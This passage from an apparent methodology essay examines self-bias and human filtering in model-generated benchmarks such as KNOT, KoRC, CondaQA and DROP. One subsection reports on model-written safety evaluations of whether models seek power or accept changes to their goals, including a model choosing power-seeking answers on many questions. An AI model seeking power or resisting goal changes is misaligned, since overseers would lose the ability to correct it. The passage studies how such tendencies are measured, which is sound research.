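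Liu and colleagues improved several small models by training them on KNOT's training data, mixed with general text and other instruction data. LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, improved from 64.2% to 90.1% on direct questions, from 38.2% to 60.2% on explicit ones and from 21.2% to 32.0% on implicit ones. Tulu-7B, which already had instruction training, gained only 3.4, 2.6 and 0.4 points. Liu and colleagues did not test training on model-written rationales or on answers alone, so it is unclear how much the human-written rationales contributed. The rationales also could not remove any advantage that the wording of the test questions gave gpt-3.5-turbo.

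It is also unclear how much of the training set people wrote. In their section on limitations, Liu and colleagues say that annotators constructed 850 items "from scratch", without a language model. But the training set has 819 questions, and elsewhere they say that annotators "label" the training data, which suggests that the annotators added answers and rationales to existing text. The Niaqornat item seems to fit this second account better, since its passage reads like generated text. If people did write all 850 items, these could have served as a comparison set for the generated ones, but Liu and colleagues report no scores for gpt-3.5-turbo on them.

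### The 0.87 correlation

The paper reports no agreement coefficient for the annotators, so readers cannot tell whether a second person would have discarded the same 8.0%. The correlation of 0.87 with human judgement that it does report is not a measure of agreement between annotators, though it is easy to mistake for one.

A program marks a model's reply by comparing it with the accepted names for the answer, such as "United Kingdom" and "UK". To test this scoring rule, Liu and colleagues sampled 100 replies from each model and had people mark them too. The correlation between the models' human and automatic scores was 0.87.

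This is decent evidence that the program ranks models roughly as human markers would. But a linear correlation of 0.87 leaves about a quarter of the variation in the human scores unexplained, so a single model could be ranked well above or below where human markers would put it. The correlation would also not reveal an error that affected all the models equally, such as marking every model ten points too low.

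Liu and colleagues cite the result as support for using automatically generated test data, but they overstate what it shows. The people and the program marked the same replies to the same questions. If a passage's style made it easier for gpt-3.5-turbo, the model would give more correct replies, and both the people and the program would mark them as correct.

### The generator's low scores

gpt-3.5-turbo, the model used to generate KNOT, did badly on it, though one might expect it to do well if the dataset were biased in its favour. The table gives its accuracy (in percent) and that of three other models, each given one worked example before answering.

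| Model | Direct | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 83.66 | 34.95 | 10.20 |
| text-davinci-002 | 87.45 | 55.02 | 30.59 |
| text-davinci-003 | 95.11 | 63.56 | 35.49 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 94.93 | 58.54 | 38.24 |

On implicit questions, gpt-3.5-turbo came 27th of 28 models. Its older relative text-davinci-003 scored more than three times as high.

These scores rule out only an advantage large enough to put gpt-3.5-turbo near the top. Suppose it would have scored 25% on the explicit questions if people had written the passages and questions from the same facts, and text-davinci-003's score had stayed the same. Then writing the test would have raised gpt-3.5-turbo's score by about ten points and still left it far behind. Without a human-written comparison set, nobody can tell this case from one with no bias.

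gpt-3.5-turbo may simply have been weak at this kind of task. *KoLA* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 28 models on 19 tasks that involve world knowledge. gpt-3.5-turbo came second overall but only 13th on KoRC, a task that also requires a model to combine a passage with remembered facts. It scored 30.9 there on a standardized scale from 0 to 100, against 50.3 for an older OpenAI model, which the paper calls InstructGPT davinci v2. KoRC has several versions, one of them with questions written by a language model, so this comparison is cleanest if *KoLA* used the human-written version. A model that scores this low could gain a good deal from familiar wording without anyone noticing.

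For the LLaMA-2 family only, Liu and colleagues also counted how often a model's mistake was the answer that would have been right before the swap, such as Greenland for Niaqornat. On direct questions, this happened at most 1.22% of the time. On implicit questions, it happened 28.24% of the time for LLaMA-2-70B-Chat and 18.24% for the 7B version, so larger chat models answered from memory more often when they had to find the reasoning steps themselves. The same count for gpt-3.5-turbo would have helped to explain its 10.20% by showing how many of its failures were answers from memory.

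### Which model wrote the questions

The argument so far assumes that gpt-3.5-turbo generated the questions, as stated in the limitations section. But an appendix on question diversity discusses whether text-davinci-003 generates high-quality questions, as if that model had written them. If it did, the questions came from the model that scored highest on direct and explicit questions and third-highest on implicit ones.

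The reference to text-davinci-003 may be left over from KoRC, a benchmark for which Yao and colleagues used that model to write questions. The two projects share several authors and an instruction for generating questions, including the typo "Job Biden". Text clearly passed from one project to the other, and the model's name could have come with it. It is equally possible that the group reused the model as well as the instruction for at least some of the questions, and had gpt-3.5-turbo write the passages.

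The README released with the data does not resolve this. It lists three question files, one for each level of difficulty, and does not name the generator. It also lists no separate file of rationales or human-written items, although Liu and colleagues had said they would release the human-annotated data as well as the generated and filtered data.

Even if text-davinci-003 did turn out to be the question writer, its high scores would not prove bias, because it might just have been the best of these models at the task. The comparison that could settle this is missing, as it is for gpt-3.5-turbo.

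### A partial comparison from KoRC

KoRC offers something close to the missing comparison, at least for the questions. It has three versions, one with questions from fixed templates, one with questions from people and one with questions from text-davinci-003. All three start from Wikipedia passages, hide the name of the person or thing that the question is about, and take their answers from Wikidata.

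*KoRC* tested text-davinci-002, the immediate predecessor of the model that wrote the questions, on every version of the dataset. On a measure that gives partial credit and penalizes too many or too few answers, it scored 25.0% on the human-written questions and 23.9% on the model-written ones. GLM-130B, an unrelated model from China, went from 14.8% to 13.8%. The two drops are almost equal, so there is no sign that text-davinci-002 benefited from its relation to the question writer. These are the most useful figures in *KoRC* for detecting such a benefit, because both models answered from a few examples. Most of the others had trained on questions from the same version they were tested on, which makes their changes in score harder to interpret.

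Yao and colleagues go further, writing that language models failed on questions "generated by themselves". Strictly, they tested no model on its own questions, since text-davinci-002 did not write them. KoRC's passages are lightly edited human text, so its results also cannot show what happens when a model writes the whole passage, as in KNOT.

For KNOT, Liu and colleagues plotted the first three words of the generated questions and were satisfied that the questions varied. Yao and colleagues made the same kind of plot for all three versions of KoRC, which let them compare the versions. The human-written questions were the most varied, followed by those from templates and then the model-written ones.

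## What human filtering removes and what it leaves

KNOT's annotators could accept a question without working out its answer. Other benchmark builders have the checker answer the question first, which makes wrong answer keys, the largest source of self-bias in *SILENCER*, much harder to miss. Neither method does much to reduce bias from the generator's style or its choice of subjects.

### Approving an item or answering it blind

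In an approval filter, the checker sees the whole item, including the answer key, compares it with the builder's criteria, and accepts or rejects it. *CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of check on programming problems generated by GPT-4.1. Three experts reviewed a sample of 300 problems, each shown together with its reference solution and tests. They checked that the tests were correct and matched the problem, and judged 89.1% of the sample valid. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the benchmark's 1,859 problems are faulty.

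In blind answering, the checker commits to an answer before seeing the key. Li and colleagues did this for OKBench, the benchmark of questions about the day's news. Four doctoral students each received 25 questions based on five articles. One question asked which location Sudan's military retook on 21 March 2025, and the options included the Republican Palace and Khartoum's airport. The students went through three steps for each article:

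1. They answered from memory, with "I do not know" as an extra option.
2. They read the article and answered again.
3. They saw the key and judged whether the article supported it exactly.

The form did not let them go back and change earlier answers. From memory, they answered 10 of the 100 questions correctly. With the article, their answers matched the key every time. (Even so, a run of 100 matches is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.)

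In the final approval check, reviewers accepted only 88 of the 100 answer keys. All 12 objections came from one student, who had just picked those same answers and later admitted being unsure about the article's date. A filter based only on this check would have discarded 12 good items.

GPT-4o answered 60% of one day's questions correctly without the article, so the students' low score from memory does not mean that models also need it.

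Li and colleagues also ran an approval check on 200 questions. The checkers judged whether each question was clear and whether it was "fresh", meaning it required that day's news. About 92% of their judgements rated the question clear, but only 66% rated it both clear and fresh. One question that failed for freshness asked when the boxer George Foreman was born. It would pass a blind-answering check, because anyone with the article could answer it. Only a checker who knows that the benchmark is meant to test new knowledge can reject it.

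Both of these were audits of samples. A model screens the questions that OKBench releases, and people do not filter them.

The table compares what the two designs are likely to catch.

| Fault | Approval | Blind answering |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | Only if the checker works out the answer | Yes, unless the checker makes the same mistake |
| Missing fact in the passage | If the checker looks for it | Usually, because the checker gets stuck |
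| Two defensible answers | Often missed, because the key looks right | Sometimes, if several people answer |
| Question off the topic or unlike its template | Yes, if the criteria mention it | No |
| Question answerable without the passage | If the criteria mention it | Only if the checker first tries without the passage |
| Too many items on one subject | No | No |
| Wording that suits the generator | No | No |

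Builders can combine human filtering with written rationales, as Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) did in *Tampered ML*, a benchmark that tests whether models can spot bad research designs. Each item pairs an experiment from a published machine-learning paper with a copy into which a model has inserted a flaw. People with graduate training first chose the sounder design and explained why, without knowing which was the original. They then saw the intended flaw and marked the item as valid, ambiguous or invalid. The explanation matters because a checker who guesses will pick the right design half the time.

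### How seeing the answer affects the checker

People who approve answers miss many errors, especially those that take some understanding to notice. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. The researchers wrote figures to go with the tables, made some of them wrong on purpose, and presented them all as an AI's readings. The workers judged whether each figure was right.

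The workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for which emissions count. A strong generator probably makes few copying errors, so its wrong answer keys are more likely to be of this third kind.

Half the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This made them object less often, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was about the same. A filter that requires a written reason for rejection but not acceptance may have a similar effect. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference. Workers with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors.

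Asking people to approve a model's suggestions can also create self-bias. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some worked unaided and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label entered the answer key if at least three chose it. People who saw suggestions tended to follow them, and the models scored significantly better against the resulting keys than against the unaided ones.

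Even careful checkers can be swayed by a model's suggestions. Many of the excerpts had several defensible labels, and seeing the model's choice was enough to tip people towards it. The resulting answer key looks human-made but partly reflects the model's choices. The effect is probably weaker for questions with one definite answer, although workers in Beck and colleagues' task, which had definite answers, still accepted many wrong ones.

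The suggestions did not save time either. On the main dataset, people took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though part of the increase came from answering an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

The obvious remedy is to hide the model's answer until the checker has given one. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which concerns labelling speakers' attributes in several languages, does this. It also gives a reason to reveal the model's answer afterwards, since people overlook things in large batches. Its annotators were nearly always right when they applied a label, but for most labels they missed many cases, often about half. The model had found some of the cases they missed. These figures come from a subset selected for disagreement between people and the model, so the annotators presumably did better overall.

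### Why a filter cannot supply missing items

Suppose the generator writes items of several types, such as different subjects or styles. Let gₜ be the share of type t among the generated items, and aₜ the share of those items that the checkers accept. The share of type t after filtering is

qₜ = gₜaₜ / Σₛ gₛaₛ

where the sum runs over all the types. In words, a type's share after filtering is proportional to its generated share times its acceptance rate. If the generator never writes a type, gₜ is zero and so is qₜ, no matter how careful the checkers are. If the checkers accept every type at the same rate, filtering leaves the shares unchanged.

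Filtering can make an imbalance worse. Suppose a benchmark should contain equal numbers of types A and B, but the generator writes 80% A and 20% B. It also writes B less well, so the checkers accept 95% of the A items and 85% of the B items. Out of every 100 generated items, 76 of type A and 17 of type B pass. A's share rises from 80% to 76/93, or about 82%.

Suppose the generator also answers 90% of A items and 60% of B items correctly, while a rival model answers 75% of each. On a balanced benchmark, they would tie at 75%. On the unfiltered items, the generator scores 84%, a lead of 9 points. After filtering, it scores about 84.5% and leads by about 9.5 points. The checkers in this example make no mistakes and discard 7% of the items, close to the 8.0% discarded in KNOT.

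Balancing this set by rejection alone would leave only 340 of every 1,000 generated items. Prompting the generator for more B items would be much more efficient, if it can produce good ones.

*Tampered ML* shows how acceptance can vary with difficulty. Ebadian and colleagues grouped items by how many of three strong models had solved them. Human reviewers found 66% of the items valid when no model had solved them, 74% when one had, and about 93% when at least two had. Items that no model solved make up 15.6% of the 1,858 released items. Removing invalid items at these rates would reduce that share to about 12%.

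Removing those items would still be right. In most of the rejected pairs, the reviewer agreed that the design had changed but didn't think it was clearly worse, and a model should not lose points for making the same judgement. But some of the benchmark's apparent difficulty comes from these doubtful items, so a filtered version would be easier. The rates are approximate because only one person reviewed each item and 82 of the 210 reviewed items came from outside the released set.

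### How much a filter helps with wrong keys

Filtering helps much more with wrong keys, which are faults in single items. Suppose 10 of 100 keys are wrong. When tested, the generator repeats seven of those errors and a rival repeats one. Both answer 72 of the other 90 questions correctly, but graded against these keys, the generator scores 79 and the rival 73.

Now suppose the checkers find eight of the wrong keys and discard those items. Two of the remaining 92 items still have wrong keys. If the missed errors are typical, the generator repeats 1.4 of them on average and the rival 0.2. Their average scores are then 73.4/92 and 72.2/92, so the false lead shrinks from 6 percentage points to about 1.3.

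The missed errors may not be typical, though, because an error the generator is likely to make may also look plausible to a person. If the generator repeats both remaining errors and the rival repeats neither, the lead is about 2.2 points. The catch rate has a larger effect. If the checkers find only three of the ten wrong keys, roughly the rate for conceptual errors in Beck and colleagues' experiment, the lead is still about 4.3 points.

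In *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (2025), experts went through 11,468 model-written questions for a cybersecurity benchmark, and a senior expert reviewed those where their answers differed from the model's. They found 1,726 faulty questions (15%), including 384 with a wrong answer key, 298 with more than one correct option, and 149 with no correct option.

These three groups make up just under half of the faults, and comparing answers is a good way to find them. Another 397 questions were only weakly related to the topic they were supposed to test, and 216 had wrong options that were too easy to rule out. An expert could answer many of those correctly without noticing a problem, so it helped that the experts also judged the questions' quality.

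The check took 672 hours, or about three and a half minutes per question. The experts also repaired 1,308 of the faulty questions. Repair has an advantage over rejection because repaired questions stay in the set, so the question types that the generator writes badly keep their share of it.

Removing faulty questions can also change how models rank on benchmarks where nobody suspects self-bias. In *BenchMarker* (2026), an automatic tool flagged writing errors in 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Removing the flagged questions moved some of the ten tested models by up to two places in the rankings, more than removing the same number of questions at random did.

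### What remained in CondaQA and DROP after filtering

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) provide the best direct evidence on what a filter leaves behind. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, they had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two human-written reading benchmarks, filtered the results, and compared models' scores on the old and new versions.

CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation. In one example, a passage says that a fire destroyed nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use his guitar after the fire. DROP tests reasoning about quantities in a passage, such as counting or subtraction. Both benchmarks also contain edits, small changes to a passage or question that test whether the model notices the difference.

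The instructions given to crowd workers did not work well as prompts, so Gill and colleagues wrote new ones over several rounds. In the final method, GPT-4 Turbo wrote eight questions for each passage, and further calls to a model checked them against the rules. The researchers kept the first question that passed every check. One of them then judged a sample of about 100 questions from each benchmark and found 72.8% valid for CondaQA and 88.7% for DROP. In an earlier pilot, all 16 DROP questions had been judged valid, so a small audit can be too optimistic.

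Sixteen language-technology researchers and doctoral students compared generated questions and edits with human-written ones, without knowing which were which, and chose the one that better met the specification. For CondaQA questions, they preferred the generated one in 35.5% of cases and the human-written one in 32.3%. For DROP questions, the figures were 25.0% and 18.8%, and most of the rest were ties.

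These leads amount to one question in a set of only 31 pairs and two in a set of 32. The researchers also preferred the generated versions for all three kinds of CondaQA edit, but for DROP edits that added a reasoning step, they preferred the human-written ones. Overall, they seem to have rated the generated material about as highly as the original. Gill and colleagues suggest that it did well because it was simpler and followed the definitions more literally, whereas people had interpreted the rules more freely.

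For the final comparison, Gill and colleagues kept only generated items that one of them had approved, and then applied a form of blind answering. Three online workers answered each question, and the researchers kept it if at least two gave the same answer. The next table shows five models' scores on the questions before any edits. CondaQA scores are percentages of correct answers, and DROP scores give partial credit for overlapping words.

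| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the generator) | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions, though Llama's gain on CondaQA was negligible. Gill and colleagues also measured how often a model answered a question correctly for a CondaQA passage and all three of its edited versions. Llama did so for 51.2% of the human-written groups but only 36.4% of the generated ones. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and o3-mini scored higher on the generated groups, and Qwen scored less than a point lower. On DROP, all the models, including Llama, scored much higher on the generated questions.

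The ranking on CondaQA also changed, with GPT-4o moving from last to first and Llama from first to third. On DROP, the order of the five models stayed the same.

These results show little sign of self-bias. The benchmark GPT-4 Turbo generated was easier, but not especially for GPT-4 Turbo. It gained 3 points on CondaQA, less than every other model except Llama, and fell from second to fourth. It stayed third on DROP. The evidence of an advantage for OpenAI models in general is mixed, since two others had the largest gains on CondaQA but Llama had the largest gain on DROP.

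The samples are too small for firm conclusions about ranking. Only 59 generated CondaQA questions and 66 DROP questions passed the filter. A score of 80% on 59 questions has a standard error of about 5 points, and the top four models on the generated CondaQA questions are within 4.4 points of each other. Their order could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o's rise of 14.3 points is larger, but it is a difference of only about eight questions.

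The difference in difficulty between the generated and human-written questions may also be smaller than it appears, particularly for DROP. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on the human-written sample but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the full DROP test set, close to its 84.8 on the generated questions. The human-written sample was therefore unusually hard. Gill and colleagues had included only questions for which earlier researchers had written a particular kind of edit, but Gill and colleagues could not fully explain the low scores.

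The filter may also have widened the gap. The two-out-of-three rule applied to the generated questions but not the human-written ones, and it removes ambiguous questions that models would often get wrong. This is probably only part of the explanation, since the human-written CondaQA questions were also longer, averaging 27 words against 18 for the generated ones. Longer questions are not always harder, but the difference is consistent with people having written more complicated questions.

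The results are good evidence that a generated question can be valid but easier than the ones people write, and weaker evidence that filtered questions rank models differently. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025), which tested systems that look up documents before answering, adds some support for the difference in ranking. Human-written questions and questions from GPT-4o mostly gave the same results for which search settings worked best with a single model, but substantially different results for which language model was best. The paper suggests that the generated questions were simpler and may have favoured GPT-4o's style, but it did not test these explanations separately.

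### What a discard rate can show

Benchmark builders often report how many items their checkers rejected as evidence that the filter was strict. *DeepSynth-Eval* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether a model can write a survey of a research field from hundreds of papers, has one of the higher rejection rates, at 70%. A model turned published surveys into 322 candidate tasks, each with a checklist of points that a good answer should cover. Six computer scientists screened and edited these, leaving 129, and a second round of checking and editing left 96.

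By these experts' standards, most of the model's output was unusable. One round of filtering also seems not to have been enough, since the second removed 33 of the 129 tasks that had survived the first.

Human filtering does not measure how many faults are left. Each task has about 200 checklist points, or roughly 19,000 across the final benchmark, and approving a task means approving all of its points. Estimating the remaining error rate would take a fresh check of the accepted tasks.

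A discard rate also cannot distinguish good checkers from bad ones. Suppose 10 of 100 items are faulty. One checker rejects those 10, and another rejects 10 at random. Both have a discard rate of 10%, but the second leaves 9 faulty items on average. Planting items with known faults, as Beck and colleagues did, would reveal the difference between the two checkers.

A high discard rate does not necessarily mean that the generator was poor. Generated questions are easy to produce, so a builder can throw away good ones. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), a benchmark of UK public health guidance, deliberately used a model-based filter that would catch most bad questions but also reject many valid ones. A low discard rate can likewise hide a generator's faults when checkers are allowed to edit, as in *DeepSynth-Eval*, because a repaired question does not count as a discard.

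The result of human filtering also depends on the criteria. In OKBench's quality check, adding freshness to clarity raised the share of unfavourable judgements from 8% to 34% for the same questions. The result may depend on the checker too. One checker passed 51 of 60 questions and two others passed 31 of 60, although they mostly judged different questions.

For judging generator bias, the reasons for rejection are more useful than the rejection rate. Zhang and colleagues describe two common reasons. Some tasks had instructions so detailed that a model could infer the checklist from them, and others relied on ticks and crosses copied from tables without enough context to check them. Both are faults in individual items, so a benchmark builder would have to count the subjects before and after filtering to know whether their mix had changed.

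### Model-written safety evaluations since 2022

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, was an early and influential use of lightly checked model-written questions in AI safety. It used language models to write tests of other models' tendencies. One resulting dataset has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as whether a model seeks power or would accept changes to its goals. People wrote roughly a third of the questions, and an early version of Claude wrote the rest, which crowd workers spot-checked.

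Researchers who re-examined this dataset in 2024 found that models often answered the human-written and model-written questions differently. The gap averaged 14 percentage points across the categories for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. In the most extreme case, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

That last comparison may be misleading. The same researchers found that the answer keys for the power-seeking and wealth-seeking categories were inverted in part of the data. If the 88% came from an inverted key, the true figure would be 12% and the gap 13 points instead of 63. Either way, spot checks did not prevent a serious problem. Blind answering should easily reveal an inverted key, because nearly every answer would disagree with it.

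Other faults were visible in the text, as some generated answer options contained hints such as "PICK THIS" and some items had no question. But the human-written questions were not a reliable standard either. A model judge gave them an average quality score of 7.2 out of 10, compared with 8.1 for the generated questions.

The researchers then generated new questions with a much stronger model and reduced the gap in answers to 2 or 3 points. They also had to identify the topics of the human-written questions and ask the model to write about those, because a stronger model alone was not enough. This fits the selection formula, since checking the old questions could not have added the missing topics.

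The models and much of the method in that work are long out of date. Asking a model whether it wants power tests its self-description, which may not match its behaviour. Newer tools such as Bloom test behaviour in simulated conversations instead.

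## What written rationales reveal and what they leave unchanged

Blind answering can show that a person disagrees with the answer key, but not which of them is wrong. It also passes a faulty item whenever the person happens to guess the key's answer. A written rationale helps with both problems because other people can check its steps. But it does little about the generator's style or choice of subjects, and if a model helps write the rationale, the generator's own reasoning can end up back in the benchmark.

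### How a rationale exposes a faulty item

Suppose a generator writes a short passage about a day trip. Mira takes the 9:40 ferry from Pell and reaches Stav 50 minutes later. The museum is a 15-minute walk from the landing. It opens at 10:15, and guided tours start every hour on the hour. The question asks for the earliest tour she can join, and the keyed answer is 11:00.

An annotator solves the item without seeing the key and writes down each step with its source:

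1. The ferry lands at 10:30, because it leaves at 9:40 and takes 50 minutes (passage).
2. Mira reaches the museum at 10:45, because the walk takes 15 minutes (passage).
3. Tours start on the hour (passage), so the next one is at 11:00.

Only then does the annotator look at the key, which matches. The table gives four faulty versions of the same item.

| Fault | Change to the item | Effect on the rationale |
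|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | The key is 10:45 | The steps hold but end at 11:00. The key is the result of step 2, so the generator probably stopped too early |
| Missing premise | The passage omits the length of the walk | Step 2 has no source, and the annotator has to assume that the walk takes no more than half an hour |
| Second defensible answer | The passage omits "on the hour" | One annotator assumes full hours and gets 11:00, while another counts from the opening time and gets 11:15 |
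| Shortcut | The passage adds that visitors from the 9:40 ferry usually join the 11:00 tour | A single step copied from the passage replaces all three |

A rationale adds most to blind answering when an item is missing a premise. With blind answering alone, most people would assume a short walk and answer 11:00, which matches the key, so the item would pass. An annotator who has to give a source for every step will find no source for step 2.

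A rationale exposes the last two faults less reliably. One annotator may think of only one of the two defensible answers, so the builder needs a second annotator. A conscientious annotator may work through all three steps without noticing that the passage gives the answer away. Asking annotators for the shortest route to the answer would probably catch more of these shortcuts.

An answer key that gives no reasons can be impossible to correct. *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) describes a pilot study in which online workers judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. The workers agreed with each other and with one of the researchers, but not with the official judgements, which came without explanations. The researchers never found out why the official judgements differed, and they switched to another dataset.

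### Auditing, training and scoring

People use rationales to audit test items, to train models, and to score the steps in a model's reply. Of these uses, only auditing can lead to repairs in the test questions. In the ferry example, the builder could correct the answer key, put back the length of the walk, add "on the hour", or delete the sentence that gives the answer away.

The repaired item is still about a ferry and a museum, and its wording is still mostly the generator's. Rationales do make it easier to count the kinds of reasoning a benchmark tests. For example, they might show that 150 of 200 items need only one addition. But rationales, like a filter, cannot add the harder items that are missing.

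Training on rationales does not change the test, as with KNOT, but the quality of the rationales still affects the model trained on them. In *Rationaleの自動生成による CoTデータセット構築*, a Japanese paper on generating rationales automatically, Yokono, Hiraoka and Sekine (2026) had a small language model explain existing answers in five styles, such as step by step or with a plan first. A second model checked that each question, rationale and answer were consistent, and two people, one after the other, then checked the rationales that passed.

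The first model produced rationales for 1,105 cases, where each case is one combination of a question and a style. Of these, 1,009 remained after the model check and 668 after the human check. Yokono and colleagues then trained the first model on the rationales and tested it on 120 questions. Some required it to choose between two options, such as which of two companies has its head office in Kyoto, and others required it to recall the answer itself. The next table shows their results in percent, averaged over the five styles.

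| Training data | Choosing between two things | Recalling the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 28.5 |
| Unfiltered rationales | 51.8 | 17.4 |
| Rationales that passed the model check | 55.1 | 18.3 |
| Rationales that passed both checks | 58.6 | 24.6 |

The human check improved results on both kinds of question, even though it left fewer training examples. But on recall questions, the model still did worse than with no training. Yokono and colleagues suspect that false statements in the rationales damaged what the model already knew. With so few test questions, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

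In scoring, a person or program checks the steps of a model's reply, often against a reference rationale. This can reveal bad reasoning behind a fluent reply. *OMIBench* (Chen, Luan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of science and mathematics Olympiad problems that each involve several images. Reviewers read rationales from o4-mini and Gemini 3 Pro for 100 of the problems and found logical errors in 46% of the key steps. Gemini 3 Pro solves only about half of the benchmark, so many of these errors presumably come from failed attempts. Scoring steps gives a fuller picture of the model but, like training, doesn't change the questions.

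### Whether giving reasons makes people more accurate

Asking people for reasons might also make them more careful. In their main experiment, McDonnell and colleagues took 700 web pages with official relevance judgements and collected five judgements per page for each of two versions of the task. Workers only rated the page in one version, while in the other they also pasted in two or three sentences from it that supported their rating. Both versions paid five cents. For the accuracy figures, the researchers counted each page as either relevant or not.

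| | Rating only | Rating and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one judge | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five judges combined | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement between judges (kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Time per page, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

These gains came without anyone reading the excerpts. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that finding a plausible excerpt for a random rating takes about as much effort as doing the task honestly, which leaves less reason to cheat.

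However, the single-judge figure for the rating-only version looks wrong. If five judges make independent errors and each is right 65% of the time, a majority vote should be right about 76% of the time, ten points below the reported 86%. The same calculation for the other version gives 94%, close to the reported 92%. The five-judge figures come from a method that gives reliable workers more weight, but McDonnell and colleagues say simple majority voting gave largely similar results. The true single-judge accuracy was probably above 65%, so the 15-point gain is probably too large. The gain from 86% to 92% is a safer estimate, and it amounts to about two fifths fewer errors.

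The two extra seconds are also a best case, because they apply to workers who had completed at least 20 tasks. These were 8% of the workers but supplied about half of the judgements. In an earlier study that McDonnell and colleagues cite, trusted annotators took about twice as long when they had to mark reasons as well as labels. Writing out the steps of a solution is much more work than copying two sentences, so a benchmark builder should expect the time to increase by closer to that much, or more.

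When McDonnell and colleagues kept only the judgements whose excerpts overlapped most with someone else's, the accuracy of the combined judgement rose from 92% to 96%. But in a larger follow-up, *Crowd vs. Expert*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) collected about 25,000 judgements on 5,000 pairs of pages and topics, and the same kind of filter lowered accuracy. Such a filter risks discarding the judgement of someone who found a different but equally good reason.

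In a third version of the task, a reviewer saw each rating and excerpt and could confirm or change the rating. One judge and one reviewer reached 85% accuracy, about the same as five people who only gave ratings. With four reviewers, accuracy rose to 96%. Reasons therefore seem to be more useful when another person reads them.

Other studies found no benefit from explanations alone. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned online workers to different ways of writing multiple-choice questions about a passage. One group only wrote questions, while another also wrote one to three sentences on the reasoning each question required and what made it hard. Each group produced about 1,500 questions.

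The explanations did not make the questions harder for models. Where all the human checkers agreed, the stronger of two test models scored 96.2% on questions written without explanations and 95.8% on questions written with them. The explanations did not make the questions sounder either. After other workers had answered the questions, the researchers discarded 4.2% of those written without explanations and 6.3% of those written with them, because most people found the question invalid or no answer had a majority. Explanations raised the cost per question from $1.75 to $2.00.

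The explanations were often useless. In a sample of 100, about 48 were duplicates or near-duplicates of others, and nearly all of those made trivial points, such as that the question needed deep knowledge. The rest were generally much better and referred to specific wrong options or to phrases from the passage. Nangia and colleagues therefore leave open whether explanations would help if the builder screened out workers who submit trivial ones.

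One of their results does hint at a benefit. To test for shortcuts, they trained a model to choose an answer from the passage and the options without the question. It was right 69.9% of the time on the first group's questions and 57.9% of the time on those with explanations. Nangia and colleagues draw no conclusion from this about explanations, and the difference may only reflect differences between the workers in the two groups.

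*Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) also reports that explanations alone did not make workers more accurate, in this case at labelling images. The system asked for explanations when workers disagreed and showed them to other workers, so the group could find where the instructions were ambiguous.

The difference between these results may be due to what people had to explain. McDonnell and colleagues' workers justified a judgement about someone else's page, and a program could check that their excerpt appeared on it. Nangia and colleagues' workers explained questions they had written themselves and could already answer, and they did so in free text, which could easily be uninformative. An audit of generated items is more like McDonnell and colleagues' task if the annotator solves each item before seeing the answer key. But none of these experiments measured how many faulty benchmark items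 a written solution exposes, which is what a benchmark builder would most want to know.

### Biases that rationales can introduce

A rationale exposes faults in a question only if its writer reasons to an answer before seeing the key. Someone who already knows the key only has to find a plausible argument for it, and may supply a missing premise without noticing. In the ferry example, a person who trusted the key of 10:45 might add the premise that Mira joins a tour as soon as she arrives.

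A rationale written to fit a known answer can also contain errors that don't affect the conclusion. One question in Yokono and colleagues' data asks whether Hemingway wrote *Moby-Dick* or *The Old Man and the Sea*. The answer is correct, but the rationale dates *The Old Man and the Sea* to 1953 instead of 1952. The model check passed this item because the question, rationale and answer were consistent and the check did not cover facts.

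Dataset builders often prescribe how to phrase rationales, as KNOT did with its templates, to make a dataset uniform. This is mostly harmless in an audit, where only the content of the steps matters. But a model trained on the rationales learns the phrasing along with the reasoning, and a program that scores a model by comparing texts may give it credit for phrasing its rationale like the reference.

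A more serious problem arises when an item has several valid solutions and the dataset records only one. An annotator could solve the ferry item backwards by noting that Mira would have to leave the landing by 10:45 to make the 11:00 tour, and by 9:45 to make the one before. The ferry lands at 10:30, so the answer is 11:00. This solution is as good as the first, but its intermediate times are different, so a scorer who looks for "10:45 at the museum" would mark it down.

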